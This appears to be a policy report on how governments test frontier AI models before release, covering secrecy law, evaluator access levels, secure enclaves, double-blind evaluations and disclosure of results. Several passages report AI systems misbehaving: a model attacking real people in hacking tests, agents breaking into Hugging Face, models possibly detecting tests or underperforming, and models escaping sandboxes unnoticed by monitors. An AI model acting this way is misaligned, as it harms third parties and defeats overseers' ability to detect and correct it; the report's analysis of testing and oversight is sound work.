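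Like the American exemption 4, section 41 covers only information that the government obtained from someone else. UK AISI could use it to withhold a developer's description of its safeguards, but probably not UK AISI's own view that they are weak. To withhold that view, it would have to rely on another exemption and usually weigh the public interest. The access agreement may also fall outside section 41, because the two sides negotiated it and neither gave it to the other.

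For example, when the nuclear regulator received a request for information about its own AI work, it released some but used section 43 to withhold technical details, costs and the names of commercial partners (ONR, 2026). It argued that disclosure would give competitors unfair insight and undermine future tenders. UK AISI could make a similar argument about developers, although the public has a stronger interest in knowing that a widely used model is dangerous than in knowing what a regulator paid for software.

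Section 23 is harder to challenge. The National Archives used it to refuse part of a request about guidance on reviewing intelligence records. If GCHQ contributed to a test of a model's hacking ability, UK AISI could withhold that contribution without weighing the public interest.

The government can also refuse to say whether it has tested a model, if confirming it would disclose protected information. In January, an MP asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. This is reasonable before a launch, when a model's existence may be secret, but less convincing once the model is on sale, particularly if the developer has already announced that the institute tested it.

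### Article 78 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains several of the protections that Britain and the United States leave to access agreements. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. It also protects investigations and security interests.

The article requires authorities to request only data that are strictly necessary, protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and delete them once they are no longer needed. Authorities may share confidential information with countries outside the EU only if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. A developer would therefore have grounds to object if the AI Office gave the developer's source code to UK AISI without such an agreement.

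Article 78 does not create a criminal offence or set a fixed period of secrecy. EU staff have a separate duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave, and they can face disciplinary action for breaking it. Article 78 preserves some exceptions in EU trade-secret law, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

Requests for Commission documents come under a separate regulation from 2001. The Commission can refuse a request if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If disclosure would harm public security, the Commission must refuse without weighing the public interest. Unlike section 41 and exemption 4, the commercial-interests exception does not depend on who produced the information, so it could cover the AI Office's own findings.

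### Drug applications and bank examinations

Drug regulators keep more secret before a decision than after it. In the United States, section 331(j) of Title 21 forbids people from revealing trade secrets about methods or processes that the Food and Drug Administration acquired through its legal powers. Before approval, the agency will not normally confirm that an application exists unless the company has already made it public. After approving a new drug, the agency publishes much of its staff's analysis, with the trade secrets removed.

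European law is also fairly open about medicines. In 2020, in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*, the EU's highest court upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report on a drug for muscular dystrophy. The company had argued that such reports should generally be presumed secret, but the court said the company had to explain specifically how release would harm it.

The approach used for drugs suits AI testing quite well, because a model's launch, like a drug's approval, is a natural point at which to reconsider secrecy. But a description of a model's weaknesses might help someone hurt other people, which a description of a drug's side effects rarely does.

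Bank supervisors usually keep their conclusions secret permanently, because news that a bank is weak can cause depositors to withdraw their money. Section 348 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prevents the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority from disclosing confidential information they receive about a firm without the consent of whoever supplied it and, if different, whoever it concerns. Exceptions let them share it for certain public functions, and they can publish summaries that do not identify anyone. Unlawful disclosure can lead to two years in prison.

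Because section 348 bans disclosure, the information is also absolutely exempt from freedom of information requests. But the section applies only to what a supervisor receives, so it does not cover the supervisor's own opinions unless they reveal something the bank supplied.

The American rules are based on ownership. The Federal Reserve treats its supervisory information, such as examination reports and ratings, as its own property, even when a bank holds a copy. The bank still owns its ordinary business records, but it needs permission to publish its examination report or advertise a good rating. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act covers examination reports in full, so a fact in a report is exempt whether the bank or the examiner produced it.

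Access agreements should settle who owns the results of AI tests. If the government controls the report, the developer cannot quote only the reassuring findings in an advertisement. But a developer with that control could prevent the government from warning anyone. A sensible compromise would let the government control its findings and the developer control the information it supplied. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has said publicly who owns the results.

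### One request for a test report

Suppose a journalist requests the full report of a test on an unreleased model. The report contains the developer's description of how it trained the model, the evaluators' scores and conclusions, and a prompt that defeats the safeguards. The table gives the likely answer for each body. For the other regulators, the equivalent is a drug review or bank examination.

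| Body | What the company supplied | What the government's staff concluded |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, under an ordinary memorandum | Withheld under exemption 4 | Open to release, unless it reveals the company's information or another exemption applies |
| CAISI, under a joint research agreement | Withheld | Can be withheld for up to five years if it is commercially confidential |
| NSA | Withheld | Withheld |
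| UK AISI | Withheld under section 41 | Depends mostly on the public interest |
| EU AI Office | Withheld, unless there is an overriding public interest | The same, with stronger grounds for secrecy during an investigation |
| Food and Drug Administration | Withheld before approval; trade secrets stay secret afterwards | Withheld before approval; largely published afterwards for new drugs |
| Federal Reserve | Withheld under exemption 8 | Withheld under exemption 8 |
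| Bank of England, as a bank supervisor | Withheld under section 348 | Depends on other exemptions, unless it reveals what the bank supplied |

The prompt that defeats the safeguards needs separate treatment. UK AISI could withhold it on security or safety grounds, and the EU AI Office could do so if releasing it threatened public security. CAISI would have the most difficulty withholding it, especially if it had an ordinary memorandum and had not classified the prompt. CAISI might argue that exemption 4 still covers the prompt because it reveals how the developer's safeguards work.

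The answer can also change with time. American and British authorities normally have 20 working days to respond, and the Commission has 15, though all three can sometimes take longer. A developer might release the model during that period and publish its own account of the tests. Whatever it published would no longer be secret, and the journalist could ask again for the evaluators' version.

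## Handling model weights, unsafeguarded models and secret test questions

Once a developer and a testing office have agreed on secrecy, they have to decide which computer the model will run on. The developer wants to keep control of its weights, and the evaluators want to keep their test questions away from the developer.

A question that reaches the developer can end up in a later model's training data, even by accident, and the model may then score well only because it has seen the answer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. A developer could also train a model to refuse the exact questions in a weapons test, which would make the model look safer than it is. Government questions can also be sensitive because a task built on classified knowledge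 may show a company what an intelligence agency knows.

Traditionally, either the evaluators had to risk handing over their questions or the developer had to risk handing over its weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026).

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three access levels for outside evaluators (AL1 to AL3). Each level includes everything in the one before it.

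| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, including from versions without safeguards; read the model's written reasoning; switch its filters on and off | Its standing instructions to the model, sensitive topics in the training data, how the safeguards work | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Retrain the model on their own examples; see how likely it thought each possible next word was | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
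| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |

Evaluators with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. At AL1, the results depend heavily on how skilfully they write their prompts. At AL2, they can also retrain the model, which can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. At AL3, they can also look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

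Deeper access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. The word probabilities available at AL2 can be enough to work out some of a model's internal dimensions. Access to its internal calculations might let a skilled evaluator reconstruct parts of the weights. Evaluators who test several companies' models could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today, but they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried AL3 methods on a closed model. They relied on public information, so they may have missed testing offices that had deeper access.

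Evaluators often get much less time than the 20 working days the proposal recommends. UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The recommended period comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and would just fit within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows.

### Where the model runs

A developer can give evaluators deep access without sending them its weights, for example by letting them inspect the model's internals over a controlled connection. Where the model runs mainly determines who could leak what, and whether anyone would detect the leak.

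| Arrangement | What evaluators can measure | What could leak | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to the developer's servers | The model's answers, and its internals if the developer allows it | Test questions, to the developer; logins, to outsiders | The developer can spot unusual use, but the government probably could not tell if the developer kept its questions |
| Testing on the developer's premises | The model, and how the developer uses and monitors it | Test questions, and unrelated trade secrets that evaluators come across | The developer, if it supervises the visit |
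| A copy on government machines | Almost anything, including answers to classified questions | The weights | Only the government |
| A sealed computing environment | Whatever both sides approved in advance | Either side's secrets, if the chips or software have a flaw | Possibly nobody |

With ordinary remote access, the developer's servers have to process each question in readable form. The developer can promise not to record the questions, but evaluators have to trust it to keep that promise. Anything an AI agent discovers during a test may also pass through the developer's servers if the model behind the agent runs on them. The AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out which organisation was running it and some of that organisation's research activities.

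The advantage for the developer is that it can see how evaluators are using an unsafeguarded model and cut off access within seconds if an unauthorized person obtains a login.

### Testing on the developer's premises

Bank examiners and inspectors of drug factories have long worked on site. In AI, private evaluators have gone first. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two visits by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models:

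- In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.
- After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

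The OpenAI visit shows that evaluators can be on site and still lack the access they need. The chief executives of both companies have since promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

A government evaluator on site could check whether a developer's safeguards work in practice, which is hard to do from outside. But they might overhear plans for an unrelated product or see a training method on a colleague's screen. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, limiting what they can take away and setting contractual cooling-off periods.

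Working on site could create conflicts of interest too. An evaluator who spends months in a developer's office may make friends there or consider applying for a job. A testing office could reduce this risk by rotating staff between developers, although each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems and would see some of its secrets.

If evaluators working on site type test questions into the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record the questions just as it could with remote access.

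### What is known about government copies

Evaluators have the most freedom when they run a copy of the model on government machines. They can use classified questions without showing them to the developer, repeat a test months later and examine the model's internals without asking permission. The developer, however, can no longer log how people use that copy or cut off their access to it.

The clearest public example of a frontier model on a government computer involves research, not pre-deployment testing. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* had described the plan for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia to share the model.

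The weights must be on Venado in some form for o3 to run there, but the laboratory's announcement does not say who can read or copy them. The model was already on sale.

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has publicly confirmed holding the weights of an unreleased commercial model. NIST has confirmed that CAISI often tests models with fewer safeguards, but evaluators can use those remotely, so this does not show that CAISI has the weights. CAISI's support for classified testing is stronger evidence but still inconclusive, because a cloud company could run the model on a classified network without giving CAISI the weights.

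The NSA's deputy director asked for "access" to every model, Defense One reported, but "access" could mean anything from a login to a full copy. When President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed the handling of weights among the terms still to be settled. Those terms may be in the unpublished White House framework.

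In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues write that they knew of no outside evaluator who had received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. A government could still have received a copy for another purpose. They also write that many evaluators get direct access to weights for certain tests, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees.

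### How a sealed environment works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. In principle, it lets evaluators test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their questions. The process has five steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it. The chip uses them to sign messages, and anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
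2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip signs a "hash", a digital fingerprint of the software running inside. The developer and the evaluators each compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to use.
4. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluators send in the questions, both encrypted.
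5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down. The chip then destroys the temporary key.

Both sides have to approve the test code, because a program could be written to copy the weights or the questions into its results. This is a problem when the code contains trade secrets. One solution is to hide the secret parts and have software check that they use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

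Users of an enclave still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company will not work together against them, and that nobody has found a way around the chip's protections. Researchers have broken into earlier kinds of enclave. An intelligence agency might therefore use an enclave for ordinary test questions but not for classified ones.

### The trial with Anthropic and OpenMined

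UK AISI tested an enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, the non-profit that CAISI now works with. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the trial used only public material. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions.

Anthropic and the institute each put its real material on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test code using the fake versions. Both organisations then reviewed and approved it, and a shared log recorded what everyone did. The real material went into an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which ran the test on an NVIDIA H100 chip, sent the results to the researcher and erased what was left.

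Anthropic could read the institute's test code but not its questions. The institute could not see the model's weights, but its researcher could see the whole architecture. Revealing the architecture did not matter for GPT-2, but a frontier model's architecture is a valuable trade secret.

Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the test took under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave. But Trask and colleagues report that writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The two reported times may cover different parts of the exercise.

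Neither figure is a good guide to how long a real test would take, because evaluators may need to ask a far larger model thousands of questions. The more informative finding is that people deciding what to run took up about 96% of the 28 minutes, so faster chips would have saved very little time.

There are several obstacles to using this method on the largest models:

- These models run on many chips at once, and the timing of messages between the chips could reveal how the model works.
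- Developers need a way to hide the architecture as well as the weights.
- Someone has to schedule long tests across many machines, track their progress and agree who pays.
- The security checks are too technical for many of the people who have to rely on them. Participants in the trial wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

Beers and Toner write that the basic research problems have been solved and that the remaining work is engineering, though there is a lot of it. That seems too optimistic, since the team that ran the trial listed leaks between chips as a problem that still needed research.

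### Double-blind tests in 2026

CAISI and OpenMined signed their research agreement in March 2026 and plan to use PySyft, the software from the British trial, for tests in which the model, data or questions must stay secret. NIST gives commercial secrets, data protection and national security as possible reasons for secrecy. Its examples of what the research could help measure are effects on workers and productivity, not hacking or weapons. CAISI has not announced any results.

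Google DeepMind went further in August, when it announced tests that used secret questions on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with unused questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government testing office, used the same method in a separate test on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

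AVERI and the Singapore institute could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see their questions or the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

*Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the tests, gives more detail. Its main result is that organisations with real secrets agreed to use the system and completed a test. Trask and colleagues do not publish the model's scores or report any attempt to break into the enclave. Most of them work for Google or OpenMined, so they have an interest in the method's success, but they are open about its weaknesses.

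One weakness is that Google could not rewrite all of its software in time, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code that handled their questions. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Another is that the enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was inside. The method is supposed to protect evaluators' questions from the developer, but here the evaluators also had to trust the developer to run the computer and vouch for it. An independent cloud company would be a better host, if Google were willing to send its weights there.

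The tests were also small, using a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of those chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger groups of machines next.

Even a much larger enclave would work better for a fixed list of questions than for exploring surprising behaviour. Both sides can approve the program for a fixed list once, but evaluators who are exploring may need new code each time they try something different. If each change took 28 minutes to approve, approving 20 changes would take more than nine hours.

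Hiding the answers from the developer also prevents it from noticing if an evaluator is using an unsafeguarded model to plan a real attack, so the testing office has to watch for this itself.

### Daily procedure

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI publishes its daily procedure for handling models. In their work on access levels, Charnock and colleagues recommend several controls that other industries already use, including temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and access only to what each person needs. For a test of an unsafeguarded model's hacking ability, a sensible procedure would be:

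1. The office lists the people who may use the model. Each gets their own login, which stops working when the test ends.
2. Evaluators use a separate account for each developer's models, and another for unsafeguarded versions. Someone testing an OpenAI model cannot open files about Anthropic's.
3. The system logs who used the model, when, which version they used, and what they opened or copied. Someone outside the test team checks the log.
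4. An evaluator who wants to move a file out of the test system asks a second person to approve it. That person looks for trade secrets, dangerous instructions and secret test questions.
5. At the end, the office deletes its copy of the model, if it had one, and gives the developer a signed list of what it has deleted and kept.

Shared logins would undermine most of this, because the log would show that someone had copied a file but not who.

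A complete log is a security risk because it contains the test questions and any dangerous answers. The office should store the prompts and answers separately from the record of who did what, and let fewer people read them. It should keep that record long after the test, because a leak may not be discovered for months. It could delete dangerous answers sooner, as long as public-records law allows it and nobody needs them to check a disputed finding.

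Two-person approval prevents careless mistakes and makes deliberate theft harder. But it cannot stop someone from memorising a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, or photographing it on a screen. The office could do its most sensitive work in a room where phones are not allowed. It would also need an approver on call, in case evaluators found a serious software flaw at night and had to warn someone quickly.

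### Proving deletion

The enclave offers the strongest proof of deletion, because destroying the temporary key makes any encrypted data left behind unreadable. A testing office with its own copy of a model could similarly store the weights only in encrypted form and destroy every copy of the key in front of a witness. Neither method rules out an unencrypted copy made earlier.

Network logs can help detect a leak of model weights, because the weights of a large model can take up a terabyte or more, and a transfer that large is hard to hide. But a test question or a prompt that defeats safeguards fits in a text message, so a clean network log is very weak evidence that nobody has leaked one.

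Evaluators have the same problem when they want a developer to delete their test questions. They can ask for a signed statement, but they cannot search the developer's servers. As a partial check, they can hold back some questions of similar difficulty and use them on the developer's next model. If that model does much better on the old questions than on the new ones, the old questions were probably in its training data.

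## Deciding who is told the results

The developer usually hears a test's result first. Other agencies, allied governments, legislators and the public may hear it later and in less detail, or not at all. Each can act on it differently. For example, a developer can repair a weak safeguard, and an export-control agency can take the model off the market.

### Telling the developer

The easiest decision is to tell the developer, because only the developer can fix a flaw in a closed model. UK AISI works with developers to turn its findings into stronger safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

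A developer might not learn how its model performed in the NSA's tests. Executive Order 14409 lets the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, as the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) noted in a letter to two White House officials. The NSA is right to worry that a detailed result can reveal what a classified test contained. But a company that hears only that its model crossed a secret threshold cannot tell which ability to restrict. The director could name the type of attack the model carried out without describing the task.

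Developers also need a way to dispute a finding. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to the Commerce Department about the June export controls on Anthropic's models (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Anthropic had received the facts behind the department's decision, and a chance to fix the problem, before the order arrived. In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked how an affected company could submit technical evidence, protect its confidential information and appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026).

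### Trade-secret checks and vetoes

A developer that reads a draft report may ask for changes to protect its secrets or because it dislikes the conclusions. The table gives some requests a developer might make if UK AISI sent it a draft about the developer's next model, with a reasonable answer to each.

| Text in the draft | Developer's request | Reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| A description of how the company trained its filter | Delete it as a trade secret | Agree, but keep the statement that the model has a filter |
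| "We defeated the safeguards in four hours" | Delete it as damaging | Refuse, because it reveals no secret |
| "The model completed 12 of 20 hacking tasks" | Change 12 to 11, because one task was faulty | Check the task and correct the number if necessary |
| "The safeguards are inadequate" | Change it to "could be stronger" | Refuse, but offer to publish the company's reply |
| The prompt that defeated the safeguards | Delete it | Agree, at least until the company has fixed the flaw |

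The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies for Congress, handles disagreements similarly. It normally gives an agency up to 30 days to comment on a draft and prints the agency's written reply with the final report.

UK AISI and Anthropic did something like this in October 2026, after investigating why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had acted against real people during the institute's hacking tests. The institute's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Anthropic published its own report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day.

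Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

This suggests that Anthropic could comment on UK AISI's conclusions but not control them. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody outside the two organisations knows what Anthropic asked UK AISI to remove. UK AISI also had its own reputation to protect. Anthropic noted that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice in such tests at the time.

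A developer with no right to change a report can still withhold its next model from the testers. Anthropic left UK AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1 about a month after the institute first disclosed the incident, but the timing is weak evidence that the disclosure was the reason. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had limited the model to American organisations and was working with the US government to widen access, which may be the real explanation. UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and published unflattering results, so it does not seem to have softened its reports to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

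### Agencies that can punish a developer

Other parts of government often have good reasons to see a result. British cyber-defence and defence-science agencies work closely with UK AISI, and they may be able to warn hospitals or power companies about a new kind of attack. Sharing a result is harder to justify to a developer when the recipient can restrict the developer's product.

In the United States, CAISI, which tests models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers and enforces export controls, are both part of the Commerce Department. No public evidence shows that CAISI's results led to the June order against Anthropic, but the House members asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports led to it, and which agencies, contractors or outside evaluators had helped prepare them.

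Several organisations had been looking for flaws in the affected models. Three days before the order, Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, announced on X that the team had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether this finding was connected to the order, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that a separate finding by Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department.

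A cybersecurity executive who had seen the research behind the order told Fortune (2026) that the research was not intended for offensive use. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential flaw should not lead to recalling a commercial product. Whoever found the flaw, the case gives developers reason to fear that a test meant to improve their safeguards could cost them weeks of sales.

American secrecy law gives developers limited protection. The Trade Secrets Act punishes unauthorised disclosure, but it does not clearly stop one part of the Commerce Department from passing a result to another for official purposes. A developer would need a promise against such sharing in its access agreement, and the terms of CAISI's agreements are not public.

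There is a strong argument against promising total separation between evaluators and regulators. If evaluators discover that a model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, it would be absurd to hide this from the only agency able to stop its release. But if every weakness could lead to a penalty, developers would volunteer fewer models and give evaluators less help, so the government would find fewer serious dangers.

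Aviation has a workable compromise. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the safety lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, cannot use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. Anonymity would not work for AI because there are so few frontier developers. But a government could promise not to use voluntary test results for enforcement unless they showed a serious and immediate danger, and to tell the developer before passing them on.

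UK AISI is not a regulator, but regulators of online safety or data protection might want its results. The duty of confidence would normally discourage UK AISI from sharing a developer's information for a purpose the developer had not accepted, unless the public interest justified sharing it. The EU AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the law, so developers can assume from the start that a bad result may lead to a fine.

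### Allied governments

UK AISI and CAISI still share some results. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and CAISI (2026) published their findings a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Sharing the result was unusually easy because Kimi K3 was already available and neither office appears to have had a secrecy agreement with Moonshot. For an unreleased American model, UK AISI would need to check whether its access agreement allowed it to tell another government. If the result drew on American classified information, UK AISI would also need the US government's permission. Intelligence agencies similarly bar the recipient of a secret from passing it on without the supplier's consent.

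The UK's AI Security Institute says it agreed in May to share research findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute, and that Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June on managing the risks of advanced AI. "Research findings" could mean general lessons about testing, so neither the agreement nor the statement necessarily gives Australian or German officials the results for a particular unreleased model.

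Governments that receive no results may still have to deal with the risks the model poses. Jones reports that the original Claude Mythos prompted crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared attacks on the financial system. A finance ministry can prepare better if it knows which attacks a model can carry out. If it overestimates the threat, it may waste money on the wrong defences.

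### Congress and Parliament

Legislators fund the testing offices and write the laws that govern them, but in both countries ministers or agency heads usually decide what to tell legislators. In the United States, an agency cannot use the freedom-of-information exemptions to withhold information from Congress. However, a letter from an individual member has no legal force, and normally only a committee or a full chamber can compel an answer.

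The members of Congress who wrote in 2026 anticipated the objection that the answers were secret. The House group offered a classified meeting, and the senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. These arrangements are sensible because a legislator can judge whether an agency treated companies fairly without anyone publishing a method of attack.

British ministers have refused to tell Parliament which models UK AISI is testing, citing commercial and security concerns. A select committee could take evidence in private. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine secret material, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, so it would be better placed to ask about GCHQ's part in a test than about UK AISI's dealings with a developer. Without such scrutiny, Parliament cannot tell whether the institute has found little to worry about or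 has chosen not to publish worrying results.

### What UK AISI tells the public

UK AISI has no general duty to publish its results, but it regularly does. On 2 December 2026 it released *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based partly on tests of unreleased models. It found that several properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening.

One test measured whether a model could escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without alerting a program that checked its actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The model still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

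Publishing the number of refusals lets readers work this out. Reporting only the 45% figure would have made the model look more dangerous, and reporting only the 16% figure would have hidden how often the model succeeded when it tried.

The institute named Anthropic's model but not every model it tested. The newest, code-named DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, and the institute did not disclose who made it. Using a code name can let the institute report a trend to other researchers without revealing an unannounced launch, but customers can't tell which product has the problem. The best time to reveal the model's real name would be when it goes on sale.

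Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 in November, three weeks before the institute published these results, so the first customers had to decide without them whether to use the model. The institute may have needed the time to check its work, but a short summary on launch day would have been more useful to buyers than a full report later.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

The American and British offices used to publish such findings together. In late 2024 they released joint reports on pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 the American office disclosed much less.

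In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect.

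The Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not address the pause directly but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy.

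The pause did not cover everything at first. In July, CAISI published the joint report on Kimi K3 and its own *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model. The Kimi K3 report compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", but its text gives their average results without naming them. The public could therefore learn that a specific Chinese model would help with hacking, but not which American models would help more.

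An innocent explanation for this difference is that anyone could already use the Chinese models, and CAISI probably owed their developers no confidentiality. Security concerns alone do not explain it well. A hacker can download an open-weight Chinese model and remove its safeguards, so a report on its abilities is at least as useful to them as a score for a closed American model.

Members of both parties objected. Budd argued in June that CAISI's reports helped researchers and let businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August to justify the block on reports, the removal of documents about the agreements and the departure of two directors.

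Khanna also pointed out in his letter that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish such findings where appropriate. Fear of helping hackers is a poor reason to withhold these findings.

The Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. The original justification had weakened by then, because the White House had declared the framework for the executive order finished, although it kept the text secret.

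The non-profit Protect Democracy filed its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* in 2026 and later sued. The Trump administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who helped set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, proposes that the centre publish one set of evaluations alongside the classified ones. He would start with biodefence, child safety and ways to identify AI-generated material. In response to the objection that this would show adversaries what to evade, he says that experts trust the algorithms protecting federal computers partly because those algorithms are public.

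The comparison with cryptography applies to test methods but not to everything a test produces. A good encryption algorithm stays secure after publication, but a secret test question loses much of its value, and a prompt that defeats safeguards gives others a way to misuse the model. CAISI could keep such questions and prompts secret and still publish a model's name, its score and a general description of the test.

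### Reporting to the White House

Former officials told the Associated Press about a request that CAISI report informally to a White House office, which the article did not name. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. ABC News reported that critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped the government would rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

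Supporters of closer ties argued that such ties could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible for such a small office. A warning about a dangerous model is also more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it.

The Associated Press account does not show that the White House changed a finding. The informality is still a problem, because a formal request to delay or rewrite a report would normally leave a record that an inspector or a court could examine later, and a phone call might not. Informality also makes it harder for evaluators to know whose instructions they must follow.

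The Justice Department faces the same tension between political direction and individual cases. Since the 1970s, most administrations have limited White House contact about particular investigations to a few senior officials. CAISI could use a similar arrangement. The White House could set priorities, such as more tests for biological risks, and receive finished results, but only a named official could discuss an unfinished test of a particular company's model, and would have to record the conversation.

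### Governments as customers, investors and opponents

An evaluator with no shares, job offer or former employer in the industry can still work for a government that wants a particular result. Section 208 would not disqualify them, because it covers their private interests and those of people and organisations close to them. A government's wish to buy a model cheaply, protect an investment or punish a critic is not a private interest, so evaluators do not have to declare it on their disclosure forms.

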